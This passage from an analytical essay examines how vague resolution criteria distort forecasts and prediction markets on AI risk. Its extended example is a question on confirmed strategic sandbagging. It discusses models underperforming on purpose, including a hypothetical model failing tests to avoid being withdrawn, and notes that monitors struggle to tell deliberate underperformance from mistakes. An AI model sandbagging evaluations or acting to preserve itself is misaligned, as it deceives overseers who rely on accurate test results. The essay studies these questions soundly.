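*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, a later evaluation from the same institute by Kirk, Souly and colleagues, seems to use "unprompted" more loosely. It calls a test unprompted when the model has opportunities to sabotage research, as opposed to a test of whether the model will continue sabotage that has already begun. By this definition, a test can be unprompted even if the evaluator builds the whole situation, so the memo case would probably count.

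The criteria also require the behavior to be "emergent", arising from the training process rather than from the user's prompt. But to study hidden abilities, researchers sometimes train a model to show an ability only when it receives a password, and that behavior also arises from training rather than from a prompt. The question's author presumably meant to exclude such models, but only the separate requirement of a hidden goal might do so. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* distinguishes "developer-induced" from "model-initiated" sandbagging, which would have been a clearer criterion.

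### What "strategic" requires

A resolver needs evidence that the model did worse than it could have and that it did so deliberately. The first is hard to show because sandbagging is measured relative to a capability that "might be unknown", as *Propensities Please* (2026) notes. The obvious evidence would be a higher score by the same model on the same questions under other conditions, but a clearer prompt or luck can also raise a score.

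Psychologists who test people for faked memory loss address the second point by looking for scores well below chance. A person who knows nothing should do about as well as chance on a multiple-choice test. Someone guessing at 100 questions with four options each will get 25 right on average, and ten or fewer only about once in 7,000 tests. A score that low therefore suggests that the person knows the right answers and is avoiding them.

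The small language models in *Below-Chance Blindness* didn't get very low scores even when researchers told them to underperform, so the absence of such a score is weak evidence that a model tried its best. A very low score wouldn't prove that a model underperformed on purpose either, because a model could also get one by misreading the instructions and picking false statements throughout.

The question requires a motive. It defines scheming as pursuing "a hidden goal distinct from its specified training objective or user instruction" by pretending to comply, in order to avoid modification or achieve some further aim. *AI Sandbagging* defines sandbagging much more broadly, as "strategic underperformance on an evaluation", and allows the incentive to be the developer's. A lab could therefore report sandbagging in this sense without meeting the question's criteria.

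A model trained to help users might do badly on a test because a high score would lead its developer to withdraw it, leaving it unable to do so. One resolver could say that the model was pursuing its training objective, while another could say that staying in service had become a separate, hidden goal.

Auditors may also avoid writing about goals. In the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, the head of Apollo Research says that current models don't really pursue coherent goals across contexts, so his team measures "covert actions" as a proxy. Under the criteria, a reported covert action counts only if it was underperformance and meets the definition of scheming. A finding written in Apollo's usual terms might therefore not count.

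Some researchers doubt that the evidence supports attributing intentions to models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) likens research on AI scheming to early attempts to teach apes language, and calls for more rigorous methods. A resolver who shares those doubts could read a model's written reasoning about failing a test and still question whether that reasoning contributed to the failure.

### What "confirmed" requires

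But the resolver doesn't have to settle any of this. The criteria require only that a listed organization "explicitly state" that the model performed worse than it could have and that the underperformance "was assessed to be intentional or strategic". This makes the question much easier to resolve, but the labs and auditors must still make the difficult judgment.

Before the question was written, the UK AI Security Institute looked for models that had underperformed on purpose. It ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests and found no model reasoning about underperforming on purpose, although a few models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently. The Institute reports that monitors sometimes have trouble distinguishing deliberate underperformance from honest mistakes, and acknowledges that it could have missed some cases.

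The question can resolve NO even if the behavior occurred. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance that some leading model will sandbag by the deadline, a 20% chance that a listed organization will find it if it happens, and a 50% chance that the organization will then explicitly call it intentional. Her forecast should be 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 6%, or slightly more to allow for a false alarm. Readers could easily and wrongly conclude that she thinks sandbagging is unlikely.

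### Three borderline reports

The following reports are invented. Each concerns the flagship model of a listed lab and, apart from the difficulty described, meets the criteria.

In the first, a lab writes that its model failed biology questions it had answered correctly elsewhere, and that the pattern is "consistent with" intentional underperformance. This should resolve NO. The lab has said that the model could have done better, but "consistent with" means only that the evidence doesn't rule out intention. The ruling would be harder if the lab had written "we assess with moderate confidence that this was intentional", because the criteria don't say how confident the organization must be. YES seems right, since that is an assessment, but someone who had forecast NO could fairly object that moderate confidence isn't confirmation.

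In the second, an auditor concludes that a model underperformed deliberately, and the lab replies that it misunderstood the task. This should resolve YES, because the criteria ask for confirmation by a lab or an auditor and don't require them to agree. It is an uncomfortable result, since any of nine organizations can produce a YES and none can prevent one. If each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly announcing a case before the deadline, the chance of at least one false announcement would be

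1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 37%

The real organizations would not be independent, since they read each other's work and sometimes test the same models. But how the question resolves will tend to depend on whichever organization is most willing to attribute intention.

In the third, a lab's head of safety writes to the resolver on the company's behalf to confirm plainly a case that the company won't publish. This should also resolve YES, because the criteria accept "credible private confirmation" if it is unambiguous. But under their final line, the question resolves NO if no confirmed instance "is reported" by the deadline, and a forecaster could argue that a private letter is not a report. The specific permission should probably outweigh the general rule. Forecasters who lost by this ruling couldn't check it, though. Nor could anyone fully verify a NO, because the resolver can't know what nine organizations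 have said in private.

### Where the ambiguity went

The long criteria name the labs, give exact dates and rule out a model that was playing a role on request. But deciding whether a model meant to fail still depends on what "emergent", "hidden goal" and "assessed" mean, and a resolver could need a further definition for each.

Extra definitions can also introduce problems that a forecaster wouldn't expect from the title. The criteria cover only a model "released" by a lab, but OpenAI, for example, tests unreleased versions for dangerous abilities. If an early version sandbags and the lab retrains it before launch, the resolver has to decide whether the two versions are the same model.

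Forecasters who wrote AI safety questions by hand had already run into such limits. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a list commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy, includes some items that have the form of forecasting questions but are labeled "unresolvable", which at least warns people not to expect a score.

### Writing questions automatically

Definitions like these take people a long time to write and check, so researchers have started to automate the work. Bosse and colleagues began with 2,000 news articles and 500 explanations of revenue forecasts for large US companies. For each text, an AI agent with web access proposed up to seven rough questions. A second agent expanded each one into a full question with background and resolution criteria, which produced 14,073 drafts.

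The second agent's instructions recommend replacing a vague concept with a part of it that is easier to define. For example, instead of asking whether China and Taiwan will go to war, the agent could ask whether either will fire more than ten missiles at the other within a day. Intention has no obvious equivalent. A below-chance score is perhaps the closest, but it would miss most cases of deliberate underperformance.

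Three other agents then rated the drafts, one on whether research and good judgment would improve a forecast, one on whether the question was ambiguous, and one on whether an AI could resolve it. Only drafts with the top rating on all three passed. Another agent made quick forecasts to identify trivial questions, but the researchers kept the few it found. Removing duplicates left 1,499 questions, about one in nine of the drafts.

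The ambiguity check covers definitions, time zones, exact thresholds and technicalities that could produce a result against the spirit of the question. The checker also considers whether ten people who read the question and its source would agree on the outcome. According to the check's instructions, whether a newspaper will print a certain statement is probably clear, but whether someone has "endorsed" something is probably not, because a reader must interpret the words. The sandbagging question seems clear because it depends on what an organization writes. But if a lab writes that its results are "consistent with" sandbagging, readers would have to interpret that wording too, and the checker would have to foresee this before any such report existed.

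The 1,499 questions all concerned events between mid-October and the end of December 2025. The human expert who checked 100 of them would have annulled three. Bosse and colleagues estimate from this that 3.9% of their questions need annulment, with a plausible range of 1.1% to 8.4%. The rate on Metaculus is about 8%.

That impressive figure supports the claim that the system's questions are about as sound as those on Metaculus. It is weaker evidence that they are better, because the range for annulments includes the Metaculus figure, and because Metaculus also hosts questions that stay open for years, during which a source may vanish or a word may change its meaning. Expert forecasters rated 149 of the automatically written questions and found 8.1% ambiguous or otherwise so flawed that they were unlikely to resolve successfully. That is about twice the estimated annulment rate, though a flawed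 question can still turn out to have an obvious answer.

### From news events to intentions

The results provide little evidence about questions on a model's intentions. Bosse and colleagues sorted their questions into 12 topics, including regulation, markets, court cases and hurricanes, but none was AI. They suggest AI development as a subject for future work.

All three annulled questions failed because data were missing. A US government shutdown had interrupted data collection in one case, and in the other two the permitted sources didn't publish the necessary figures. No question in the sample was annulled because careful readers disagreed about a word, which is the main danger with "intentional". This may be partly because the strict filter discarded most drafts. The low annulment rate could therefore partly reflect the system avoiding difficult subjects rather than wording them well.

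Intentions also differ from many news events in that an official statement can't settle them. One forecasting question was whether the US Food and Drug Administration would approve a particular eye drug. The agency's decision determines whether the drug is approved, so a resolver only has to find that decision. A lab's statement that its model failed on purpose is only evidence about the model, and the lab could be wrong. An AI resolver could therefore apply the criteria perfectly and still leave a reader misinformed about whether the model meant to fail.

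Some of the questions are more like asking whether a model underperformed on purpose. For instance, one asked whether Poland or Romania would officially confirm that a Russian drone or missile had entered its airspace, which also depends on what an interested party says. But radar records or wreckage can show where a drone went, and no comparable record exists of what a model intended.

An AI resolver would also have practical trouble, even though FutureSearch's resolver got only an estimated 5% of these questions wrong. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* reports that its agents struggle to prove that something obscure did not happen, because a search that finds nothing is weak evidence. A confirmed case of sandbagging in a leading model would probably make headlines, but a cautious sentence deep in a technical report might not. The agents also have trouble extracting specific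 values from long PDFs, which is how labs publish many of their test results.

The resolver has instructions to be "extremely literal" and to let the criteria override any reasonable interpretation of the question. Following these instructions would probably produce the same answers to the three invented reports (NO, YES and YES). It would not help with a model trained to respond to a password, because that answer depends on what the author meant by "emergent".

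*Paper-to-Forecast* (Hillebrandt, 2026) is the closest attempt to apply this approach to AI. Hillebrandt used FutureSearch's tools to write questions from research on AI governance, automated AI research, cybersecurity and biosecurity. An AI model scores each question from 0 to 100 on whether ten independent readers would agree on the outcome, and the system rejects any question that scores below 60. Another agent looks for plausible events that would make the question ambiguous, such as the loss of a source, and a third rewrites or drops the risky questions. This process reduced more than 300 drafts to 16 finished questions.

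The search for awkward cases is a sensible addition and might have caught the problem of the unreleased model. But the ten readers are imaginary, and an AI model may be poor at predicting where real people would disagree about intention. Hillebrandt gives "Will X by December 31, 2027?" as a typical form for the drafts, so it could be 2028 before anyone knows how many such questions had to be annulled.

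## How unclear wording changes a combined probability

A forecast on whether a lab will confirm that its model failed on purpose combines a judgment about the model with a judgment about what the lab will write. Forecasts on other unclear questions also combine a judgment about the world with one about how the resolver will decide, but readers see only the combined probability.

A question can resolve YES in two ways. Either the event happens and the resolver counts it, or the event doesn't happen and the resolver rules YES anyway, because a source was wrong or the wording covers something its author never had in mind. Both can't occur at once, so their probabilities add up:

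P(YES) = P(event) × P(YES if it happens) + P(no event) × P(YES if it does not)

Suppose a forecaster sees a 2% chance of an AI disaster before the deadline. If one happens, she gives the resolver a 90% chance of recognizing it. If none happens, she still sees a 5% chance of a YES, perhaps because the resolver blames AI for an accident that had other causes. Her best forecast is

0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.018 + 0.049 = 6.7%

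About 73% of that figure comes from mistaken resolution, so anyone who reads it as her probability of a disaster will think that probability is more than three times as high as it is.

The problem is worst for rare events, because they offer few chances for a correct YES and many for a mistaken one. In the table, the resolver's habits stay the same and only the event changes.

| Chance of the event | Best forecast | Share from mistaken resolution |
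|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 5% |
| 20% | 22% | 18% |
| 2% | 6.7% | 73% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 98% |

If better safeguards cut the chance of the disaster from 2% to 0.1%, a twentyfold reduction, the forecast would fall by less than two percentage points. It is just as difficult to infer the chance of the disaster from the forecast. A reader who sees a forecast of 6.7% and puts the chance of a mistaken YES at 4% will infer a 3.1% chance of the disaster, while one who puts the chance of a mistaken YES at 6% will infer 0.8%.

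Questions are sometimes resolved YES by mistake. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a Polymarket question on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. The price had fallen towards zero, but the rules relied on maps by the Institute for the Study of War. A few hours before the resolution, the institute's map wrongly showed the town under Russian control. Polymarket resolved the market YES, and the institute later said the change to its map was unapproved.

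A 5% rate of mistaken YES rulings would be far too high an estimate for most markets, since traders challenge only about one Polymarket outcome in 320. But even if only one ruling in 320 were a mistaken YES, those mistakes would account for about three-quarters of the best forecast of a YES resolution for an event with a 0.1% chance of happening.

### Two readings of one question

The forecaster in this example knows what the question means and is unsure only how it will be resolved. Forecasters can also disagree about the meaning without realizing it. Suppose a question asks whether AI will cause a "major disaster" by 2030. People who take this to mean mass deaths all answer 30%, and people who also count large financial losses all answer 80%.

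| Share using the broad reading | Mean forecast | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 30% |
| 60% | 60% | 80% |

In the second row, some forecasters read the question differently, though their views about AI are unchanged. A few news stories that call a market crash a "disaster" could be enough to cause this. The mean rises by ten points, while the median rises by 50 because the middle forecaster now belongs to the other group. The Metaculus community prediction is a weighted median, so it could jump in the same way, although the jump would usually be smaller because real forecasts are more spread out.

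Adding more forecasters would not remove this error. Random mistakes tend to cancel out in a large crowd, but everyone who uses the wrong reading errs in the same direction. If 40% use the broad reading and the resolver uses the narrow one, the mean will be around 50% whether 25 or 2,500 people answer, which is 20 points above the answer of those who used the narrow reading.

A large crowd makes the median steadier, but it settles on the more popular reading, which may not be the resolver's. If each person has a 40% chance of using the broad reading, broad readers will be the majority in about 15% of groups of 25 and in almost no groups of 2,500.

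A forecast of 50% could also be right. If all the forecasters know about both readings and give the resolver a 40% chance of choosing the broad one, each should say 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 80% = 50%. The divided crowd's published number is also 50%, so only the individual forecasts would show the difference. They would cluster around 50% in the crowd that knows about both readings, and around 30% and 80% in the divided crowd.

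Forecasters' comments sometimes suggest that they interpret the same question differently. In October 2024, the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) published six members' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, which ranged from 1% to 40%. One comment based an estimate on the chance that AI would kill a million people. Another cited Metaculus forecasts on the death of a tenth of humanity and on an event with 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage. These disasters differ greatly in scale, but the forecasters may have used whatever evidence was at hand rather than interpreted "catastrophe" differently.

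The method of combining such scattered forecasts also affects the result. Samotsvety gave a combined figure of 9.7%, while the median of the same six estimates is 13% and the mean is 17%. The group describes its figure as a geometric mean of the probabilities, but that would be 8.7%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9.7%.

The gap between the mean and median forecast is smaller in larger crowds. In *Ragnarök Question Series*, the Metaculus user Tamay asked whether a global catastrophe, if one occurred, would be due to an AI failure. In October 2024 the median of 368 forecasters was 35% and the mean was 40.2%. A few very high forecasts could produce that gap even if everyone read "due to" in the same way.

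### Doubt about the event and doubt about the rules

The two kinds of doubt are easiest to tell apart when an event has happened but the resolver has not yet ruled. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases*, examined what looks like such a case. Traders exchanged $269 million in a market on whether US forces would enter Iran by 30 April 2026.

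The study looked for insider trading by measuring how much of the price's total move came before the news. The market opened at 25 cents on 18 March. The price was 33.5 cents just before 3 April, the date news reports gave for a US special operations rescue inside Iran, and YES shares later paid a dollar. The share of the move that came before the news was therefore (33.5 − 25) / (100 − 25), or about 11%.

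The market's average price fell from 26 cents on 3 April to 17 cents the next day, 1.5 cents the day after and 0.2 cents on 8 April. Early on 9 April, the market resolved YES. Nechepurenko concludes that traders knew about the operation but decided it would not count as US forces entering Iran. If so, the price after 3 April mainly reflected doubt about the criteria.

The study identifies this doubt but doesn't measure it. In a companion paper, *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, Nechepurenko (2026) notes that a common test of trading skill would label the people who bought NO "unskilled losers", although they were responding to public facts about an ambiguous rule. Nechepurenko knows of no test that separates the two kinds of doubt.

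The prices also need checking. On 8 April the market still had three weeks to run, so a YES price of 0.2 cents would mean that traders saw almost no chance that this entry would count or that another would follow. NO shares would have had similar prices if traders had quickly accepted that the operation counted, and Nechepurenko doesn't report checking whether the two were mixed up. Until someone checks, the market is a good illustration of doubt about criteria but weak evidence of how large that doubt can get.

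Venezuela's presidential election of July 2024 is a clearer case. The government announced that Nicolás Maduro had won, and the opposition published figures showing that Edmundo González had. Polymarket's rules made official information the primary source but added that "a consensus of credible reporting will also suffice". On 2 August, the price implied a 75% chance that the market would resolve for Maduro. By 5 August, this had fallen to 57%. The next day the market, with $6.15 million bet on it, resolved for González. Metaculus's rules also mentioned official results and other credible sources, but it resolved its question for Maduro.

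In *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful*, the LessWrong user aphyer (2024) doubts that anyone seriously believed Maduro had won legitimately. The 75% price was therefore mostly a forecast of how the market would be resolved, and a reader who took it as the chance that Maduro had won the vote would have been badly misled.

### Can traders price the resolver's habits?

Commenters on the post replied that most markets resolve unambiguously and that traders can account for ambiguity in the rest. They argued that if a resolver is known to interpret rules literally, the price will reflect this, and that someone who trades in thousands of markets should win about as many ambiguous rulings as they lose. In the discussion of an earlier post, *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, one trader recommended asking the resolver how they would rule in a hypothetical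 case.

These answers work well for traders, because a trader who knows the resolver well can estimate every term in the formula and set a sensible price. But the price shows only the total, so a reader who wants to know how likely the event is can't separate that from how the resolver is likely to rule. The earlier post gives the example of a market on whether Russia would use chemical weapons in 2022, resolved by the market's author. A hedge fund choosing between a probability of 5% and 10% would do best to research how sympathetic the author was to each side.

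aphyer compares an ambiguous market to a security that has a 95% chance of tracking Google's share price and a 5% chance of tracking the number of hairs on its chief executive's head. Traders could put a price on it, but when the price dropped, nobody could be sure that the company had received bad news. One commenter replied that random events move ordinary shares too, and that an investor could easily check whether a change in the rules was responsible. That is true of a clarification that the resolver announces, but much harder when traders have only gradually changed their guesses about the resolver.

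Ambiguity also makes it harder to correct a wrong price. Suppose YES costs 70 cents on one exchange and 80 cents on another. A trader can buy YES on the first and NO on the second for 90 cents in total. If the exchanges rule the same way, one share pays a dollar. If the first rules NO and the second rules YES, both shares are worthless. Once the chance of that exceeds 10%, the trade loses money on average unless the opposite split, which pays two dollars, is also likely. The gap between the exchanges can therefore persist.

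Precise rules don't prevent all such losses. According to a comment on the earlier post, a Kalshi market on student debt carefully defined "broad-based debt relief" but required the government to grant it through a law or an executive order. The government granted it another way, so traders who had correctly predicted the relief still lost their bets. In the formula, the chance of a YES if the event happened was much lower than they had assumed.

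Astral Codex Ten reports two similar cases. Kalshi settled a market on the size of the 2025 Oscars audience using the New York Times's first figure, although the paper published a higher one the next day. In January 2026, US forces bombed Venezuela and captured Maduro, but Polymarket ruled that this wasn't an "invasion" because its rules required an attempt to control territory. A few months later, traders were arguing over whether an interim agreement with Iran counted as "permanent" peace (Dina, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, 2026).

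Astral Codex Ten considers most such cases honest ambiguity, and points out that Polymarket resolves about a thousand markets a month, so a few will inevitably go wrong. That is a fair defense of prediction markets in general, but the ambiguous cases tend to be the controversial ones, for which people most want a trustworthy number. AI questions may be more ambiguous than average. One commenter on aphyer's post guessed that a third of Metaculus's AI questions were ambiguous enough to shift the commenter's own forecast by more than ten percentage points.

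### Questions missing from the record

Readers who can't judge a forecast directly might look at the forecasters' track record. That record covers only resolved questions, so it can be misleading when other questions have been annulled.

Suppose forecasters answer a hundred questions about possible AI incidents, each with a 10% chance of happening, and ten incidents happen. In five of them, people can't agree whether AI was the cause, so the resolver annuls those five questions. The 90 questions without an incident all resolve NO. That leaves five incidents in 95 resolved questions, or 5.3%.

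A forecaster who said 10% every time was right about how often incidents occurred but will appear to have exaggerated the danger. A rival who said 5% will appear almost perfectly accurate and get a slightly better Brier score, 0.050 against 0.052. If the resolver had counted all ten incidents, the first forecaster would have had the better score, 0.090 against 0.093. The bias could also be in the opposite direction, for instance if a source stopped publishing because there was nothing to report.

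As with OpenAI's persuasion rating, forecasters who foresee the annulments do best to predict only the questions that will be scored, so here they do better saying 5.3% than 10%. Rethink Priorities adds that annulment gives forecasters less reason to take part.

In 2019, the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned questions for a large AI tournament on Metaculus, with time horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. Some of the other 42 were not due yet, and the published analysis doesn't give the number that Metaculus had closed as ambiguous, so the remaining 38% can't be treated as the share of unclear questions. At the platform's usual rate of about 8%, about six would have been closed as ambiguous and 36 would still have been waiting for an answer.

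Questions that aren't due yet will probably join the record later, but annulled ones never will. Without the unfinished questions, the record is weighted toward short-term forecasts. The analysis found no strong evidence that forecasts over about two years were worse than those over less than one, but it couldn't test the six-year forecasts. Because annulled questions are also missing, the record is a guide only to forecasts on clear questions.

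Most of the tournament's questions were clear, such as those about benchmark scores, the speed of computer chips, the number of research papers and the stock market value of technology companies. Even so, the combined forecasts only narrowly beat chance. They underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. These results are weak evidence of how well the same crowd would forecast an AI disaster, where people may disagree about what caused it and how much harm it did.

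### Comparing forecasts of AI disasters

Published forecasts of AI disasters range from a small fraction of 1% to 80%, largely because they define a disaster differently. Two Metaculus questions concern events caused by an AI malfunction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records.

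*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. The study covered 24 types of risk, and each of the 272 experts rated only those they knew about. The table gives the result for the highest-rated risk, AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or designing weapons.

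| Forecast | What counts | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, October 2025 | 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Before 2032 | 80% |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage | Before 2032 | 40% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, mid-2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | End of 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70% |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization | 2030 | 21.5% |
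| Earlier tournaments, cited by Saeri and colleagues | About 800 million deaths | 2030 | 0.01% to 0.35% |

An event can meet any of these definitions through either deaths or cost, but the ratio between the two thresholds varies widely. Dividing the cost threshold by the death threshold gives $10 million per death in the easier Metaculus question, $200 million in the harder one, $2 billion in the Forecasting Research Institute's definition and only $100,000 in the Delphi study's. An event is therefore more likely to meet the Institute's definition through deaths, and the Delphi study's through cost.

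Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) began its report on the Delphi study with a one-in-five chance that AI would become able to produce dangerous weapons or would do harm that "could kill millions". It gave the full definition further down, but many readers will remember the opening. If experts give a 21.5% chance to any of three outcomes, as in the study, their chance for a million deaths can't be higher than that, but it could be 20% or 1%.

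Saeri and colleagues warn that some experts may have concentrated on financial loss because it is easier to quantify. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. They acknowledge that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line that their summary emphasizes. The published margin of error for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, accounts for the choice of experts but not for different readings of "catastrophic".

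The easier Metaculus question and the Institute's survey seem to conflict. The survey allows 19 more years and requires fewer deaths, so its probability should be higher, but it is at least ten points lower. Any malfunction that kills 100 people should meet both definitions. The forecasts can be consistent only if at least ten points of the Metaculus figure come from events that cost between $1 billion and $100 billion and kill fewer than 50 people. That is plausible, but the two groups of forecasters may also disagree about the risk or interpret "AI-driven" differently.

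Wording can affect forecasts even when no money is involved. In their 2023 survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues asked for the probability of AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. Other respondents were asked about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the narrower question should not have received the higher answer. The means, 16.2% and 19.4%, differ by more than chance would normally produce. Naming a specific cause probably made the outcome seem more likely.

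### What a policy reader can infer

The Delphi study's 21.5% from late 2025 and the Institute's 62% from mid-2026 are not directly comparable, because the threshold, the deadline and the experts all changed. An official who compared them might wrongly conclude that experts' fears had tripled in half a year.

Adding up the Delphi study's risks would also be a mistake, because the categories overlap. The same AI-assisted bioweapon could belong to two of them. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues say they did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe.

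Some percentages are forecasts of how many people will give a certain answer, not probabilities of an event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, about an earlier round of its expert panel, originally presented 23% as the probability of a scenario of rapid AI progress. In fact, the average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that this scenario was the closest match to actual AI progress. After critics objected, the Institute changed the wording to match the question.

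Changes in the forecast on a single question are more informative than comparisons between questions. In October 2024 a Samotsvety forecaster quoted 25% for what appears to be the harder Metaculus question in the table, and a year later it stood at 40%. If the resolver's habits stay the same, the formula gives

change in forecast = change in P(event) × [P(YES if it happens) − P(YES if it does not)]

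The term in brackets can't exceed 1, so a 15-point rise in the forecast means the forecasters' probability of the event rose by at least 15 points. This assumes that the crowd and its reading of the question stayed the same, which an official could check by looking at who forecast and whether anyone had edited the rules.

In the Delphi study, the same experts estimated each risk twice, first assuming that organizations and governments carried on as before and then assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce it. For dangerous capabilities, the probability of catastrophe fell from 21.5% to about 12%. An official can reasonably infer that the experts expect such efforts to help substantially, because each expert probably pictured much the same kind of catastrophe both times. The figures don't show which efforts would help, since the study left "pragmatic" undefined and the experts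 may have imagined different policies. They also don't show how many of the avoided catastrophes would have been deadly, which a health ministry would need to know before deciding how many hospital beds to prepare.

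## Ways to settle or score questions that have no clear answer

Many vague concepts can be split into more specific questions. For example, a health ministry that wants to know how bad an AI catastrophe might be could ask for separate forecasts of deaths and financial losses. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) reports that one forecaster knew of at least five ways to define "human-level AGI". The essay recommends asking several overlapping questions and combining them into an index, as the research center CSET did in its report *Future Indices*.

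### Several narrow questions instead of one

A question writer could ask three questions about hallucination in the same chatbot, with all testing done in December 2028. The forecasts in the table are invented.

| Question | What it covers | Forecast of YES |
|---|---|---|
| Without web search, does it answer at least half of 2,000 factual questions and get fewer than 5% of the 2,000 wrong? | Guessing when it doesn't know | 30% |
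| With web search, do fewer than 1% of its answers to 2,000 ordinary requests contain a serious false statement? | Everyday use | 60% |
| Do lawyers find no invented case in 100 legal briefs it has written? | Work in which one error is costly | 20% |

If only the second question resolves YES, web search is probably masking the model's tendency to guess. If only the first does, the model may decline questions when it should but misread the pages it finds. If the first two resolve YES and the third NO, the length of the briefs could explain it. If the model invents one citation in 200, a brief with 20 citations has about a 10% chance of containing an invented citation, and a hundred such briefs will almost certainly contain at least one.

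The three forecasts average 37%, which is the share of the questions that forecasters expect to resolve YES, not the chance that AI will have stopped hallucinating. The index also depends on how the questions are weighted, and giving the legal question half the total weight would lower it to about 33%. Readers should therefore see the separate forecasts as well as the index.

People can agree on all the narrow forecasts and still disagree about the broader concept. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone may expect human-level AI to arrive late because they distrust benchmarks, not because they expect slow progress on them. It describes this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and the AI company Mechanize. A set of proxies at least shows where people disagree.

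*Hurdles of using forecasting* notes that a bundle of similar questions takes more work, which is the main drawback, and can be dull to forecast. It also says that some concepts, such as "disempowering humanity", remain ambiguous however many questions one asks.

### Numbers and test conditions

Each narrow question still needs precise criteria. *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, 2025) gives probabilities for several dozen AI developments, many adapted from questions on the prediction-market site Manifold. Ren and Khoja both work at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that builds AI benchmarks.

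One of their questions is whether an AI system will be able to rewrite a major program from the programming language C into Rust by the end of 2028. The original must have more than 500,000 lines of code, and the new version must pass all the project's existing automated tests. A resolver can easily check both conditions. But the open-source community must also "mostly agree after several months" that the program still works substantially as before. If an AI finishes the rewrite in November 2028, it isn't clear whether agreement reached in February 2029 would count.

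A numerical threshold also needs a sample size. Another question asks whether AI can watch a chess game and detect when a player touches one piece but moves another, which the rules forbid. The system should miss fewer than 1% of blatant violations, but Ren and Khoja don't say how many videos the test should include. A system that misses exactly 1% has about a 37% chance of a perfect score on 100 videos, and it takes about 300 videos to bring that chance down to 5%.

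They also give an 85% chance that AI will be able to write persuasive legal briefs "without hallucinating any cases" by the end of 2027. This is an easy test if one brief without invented cases is enough, but if every brief must meet that standard, a single invented case anywhere would resolve the question NO. The third hallucination question avoids this problem by fixing the number at 100.

A threshold works best when the result isn't close. Ren and Khoja gave a 90% chance that by March 2027 AI agents would succeed at least half the time on software tasks that take people eight hours or more. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. METR had changed its test, but the change hardly matters with a margin that wide.

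Metaculus' *Question checklist* asks authors to use absolute dates. Ren and Khoja's question about a movie script "in early 2028" doesn't give one.

Numbers can make a question look more precise than it is. *AI safety forecasting questions* defines the share of labor that AI has automated by comparing the human hours needed to produce the outputs of 2023 with the hours needed later. It counts close substitutes, such as ordering screens that replace restaurant staff. The definition is careful, but according to the list, resolving such a question might take a small research project, and whoever does it has to judge what counts as a close substitute.

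### A panel named in advance

The list relies on a "resolution council", a panel that gives its best estimate when no source can settle a question. The council would decide, for instance, when AI had generated the designs in at least 15% of new US patents. It would also estimate how much the Chinese government spends on training AI models between 2024 and 2040, a figure that China is unlikely to publish, according to the list.

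A panel is most useful if it will have evidence that forecasters lack. The list also includes a question about how much risk of extinction or permanent AI takeover would come from the first training run at least ten times the size of GPT-4's. According to the list, having a council resolve this question "defeats the point a bit", because the council might know no more than the forecasters.

Metaculus reserves its Resolution Councils for questions that could be among the most important 1% on the site. If a member isn't available, Metaculus may choose a replacement. The question can then still be resolved, but forecasters who had studied the original member's views may find that someone else decides the outcome.

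Suppose a panel of five must decide whether a model failed a safety test on purpose. In the resolution criteria, the question writer could name the five members and two reserves, and exclude anyone with a financial interest in the lab. The writer could also set a closing date for evidence and require the panel to publish that evidence, apart from test logs that would be dangerous to release. Panel members could write down their votes before discussing the case, so that a confident colleague doesn't sway them. They could also rule on a few invented cases before the question opens, which would show forecasters how they interpret "on purpose".

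The criteria must also say what happens if the panel splits. One option is to follow the majority, and another is to resolve the question to the share of YES votes, so that a 3–2 vote counts as 60%. Suppose a forecaster thinks each member has an independent 60% chance of voting YES. Under the second rule, her best forecast is 60%. Under majority rule it is the chance of at least three YES votes:

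10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 68%

If the members always vote together, the answer is 60% under both rules. Resolving to the share has the advantage of showing readers how divided the panel was, while majority rule gives the same YES for a 3–2 vote as for a unanimous one.

Neither rule helps if all five members share a mistaken view. A panel also takes time and money, and its members may lose interest before a long-running question ends.

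### Forecasting what a judge will conclude

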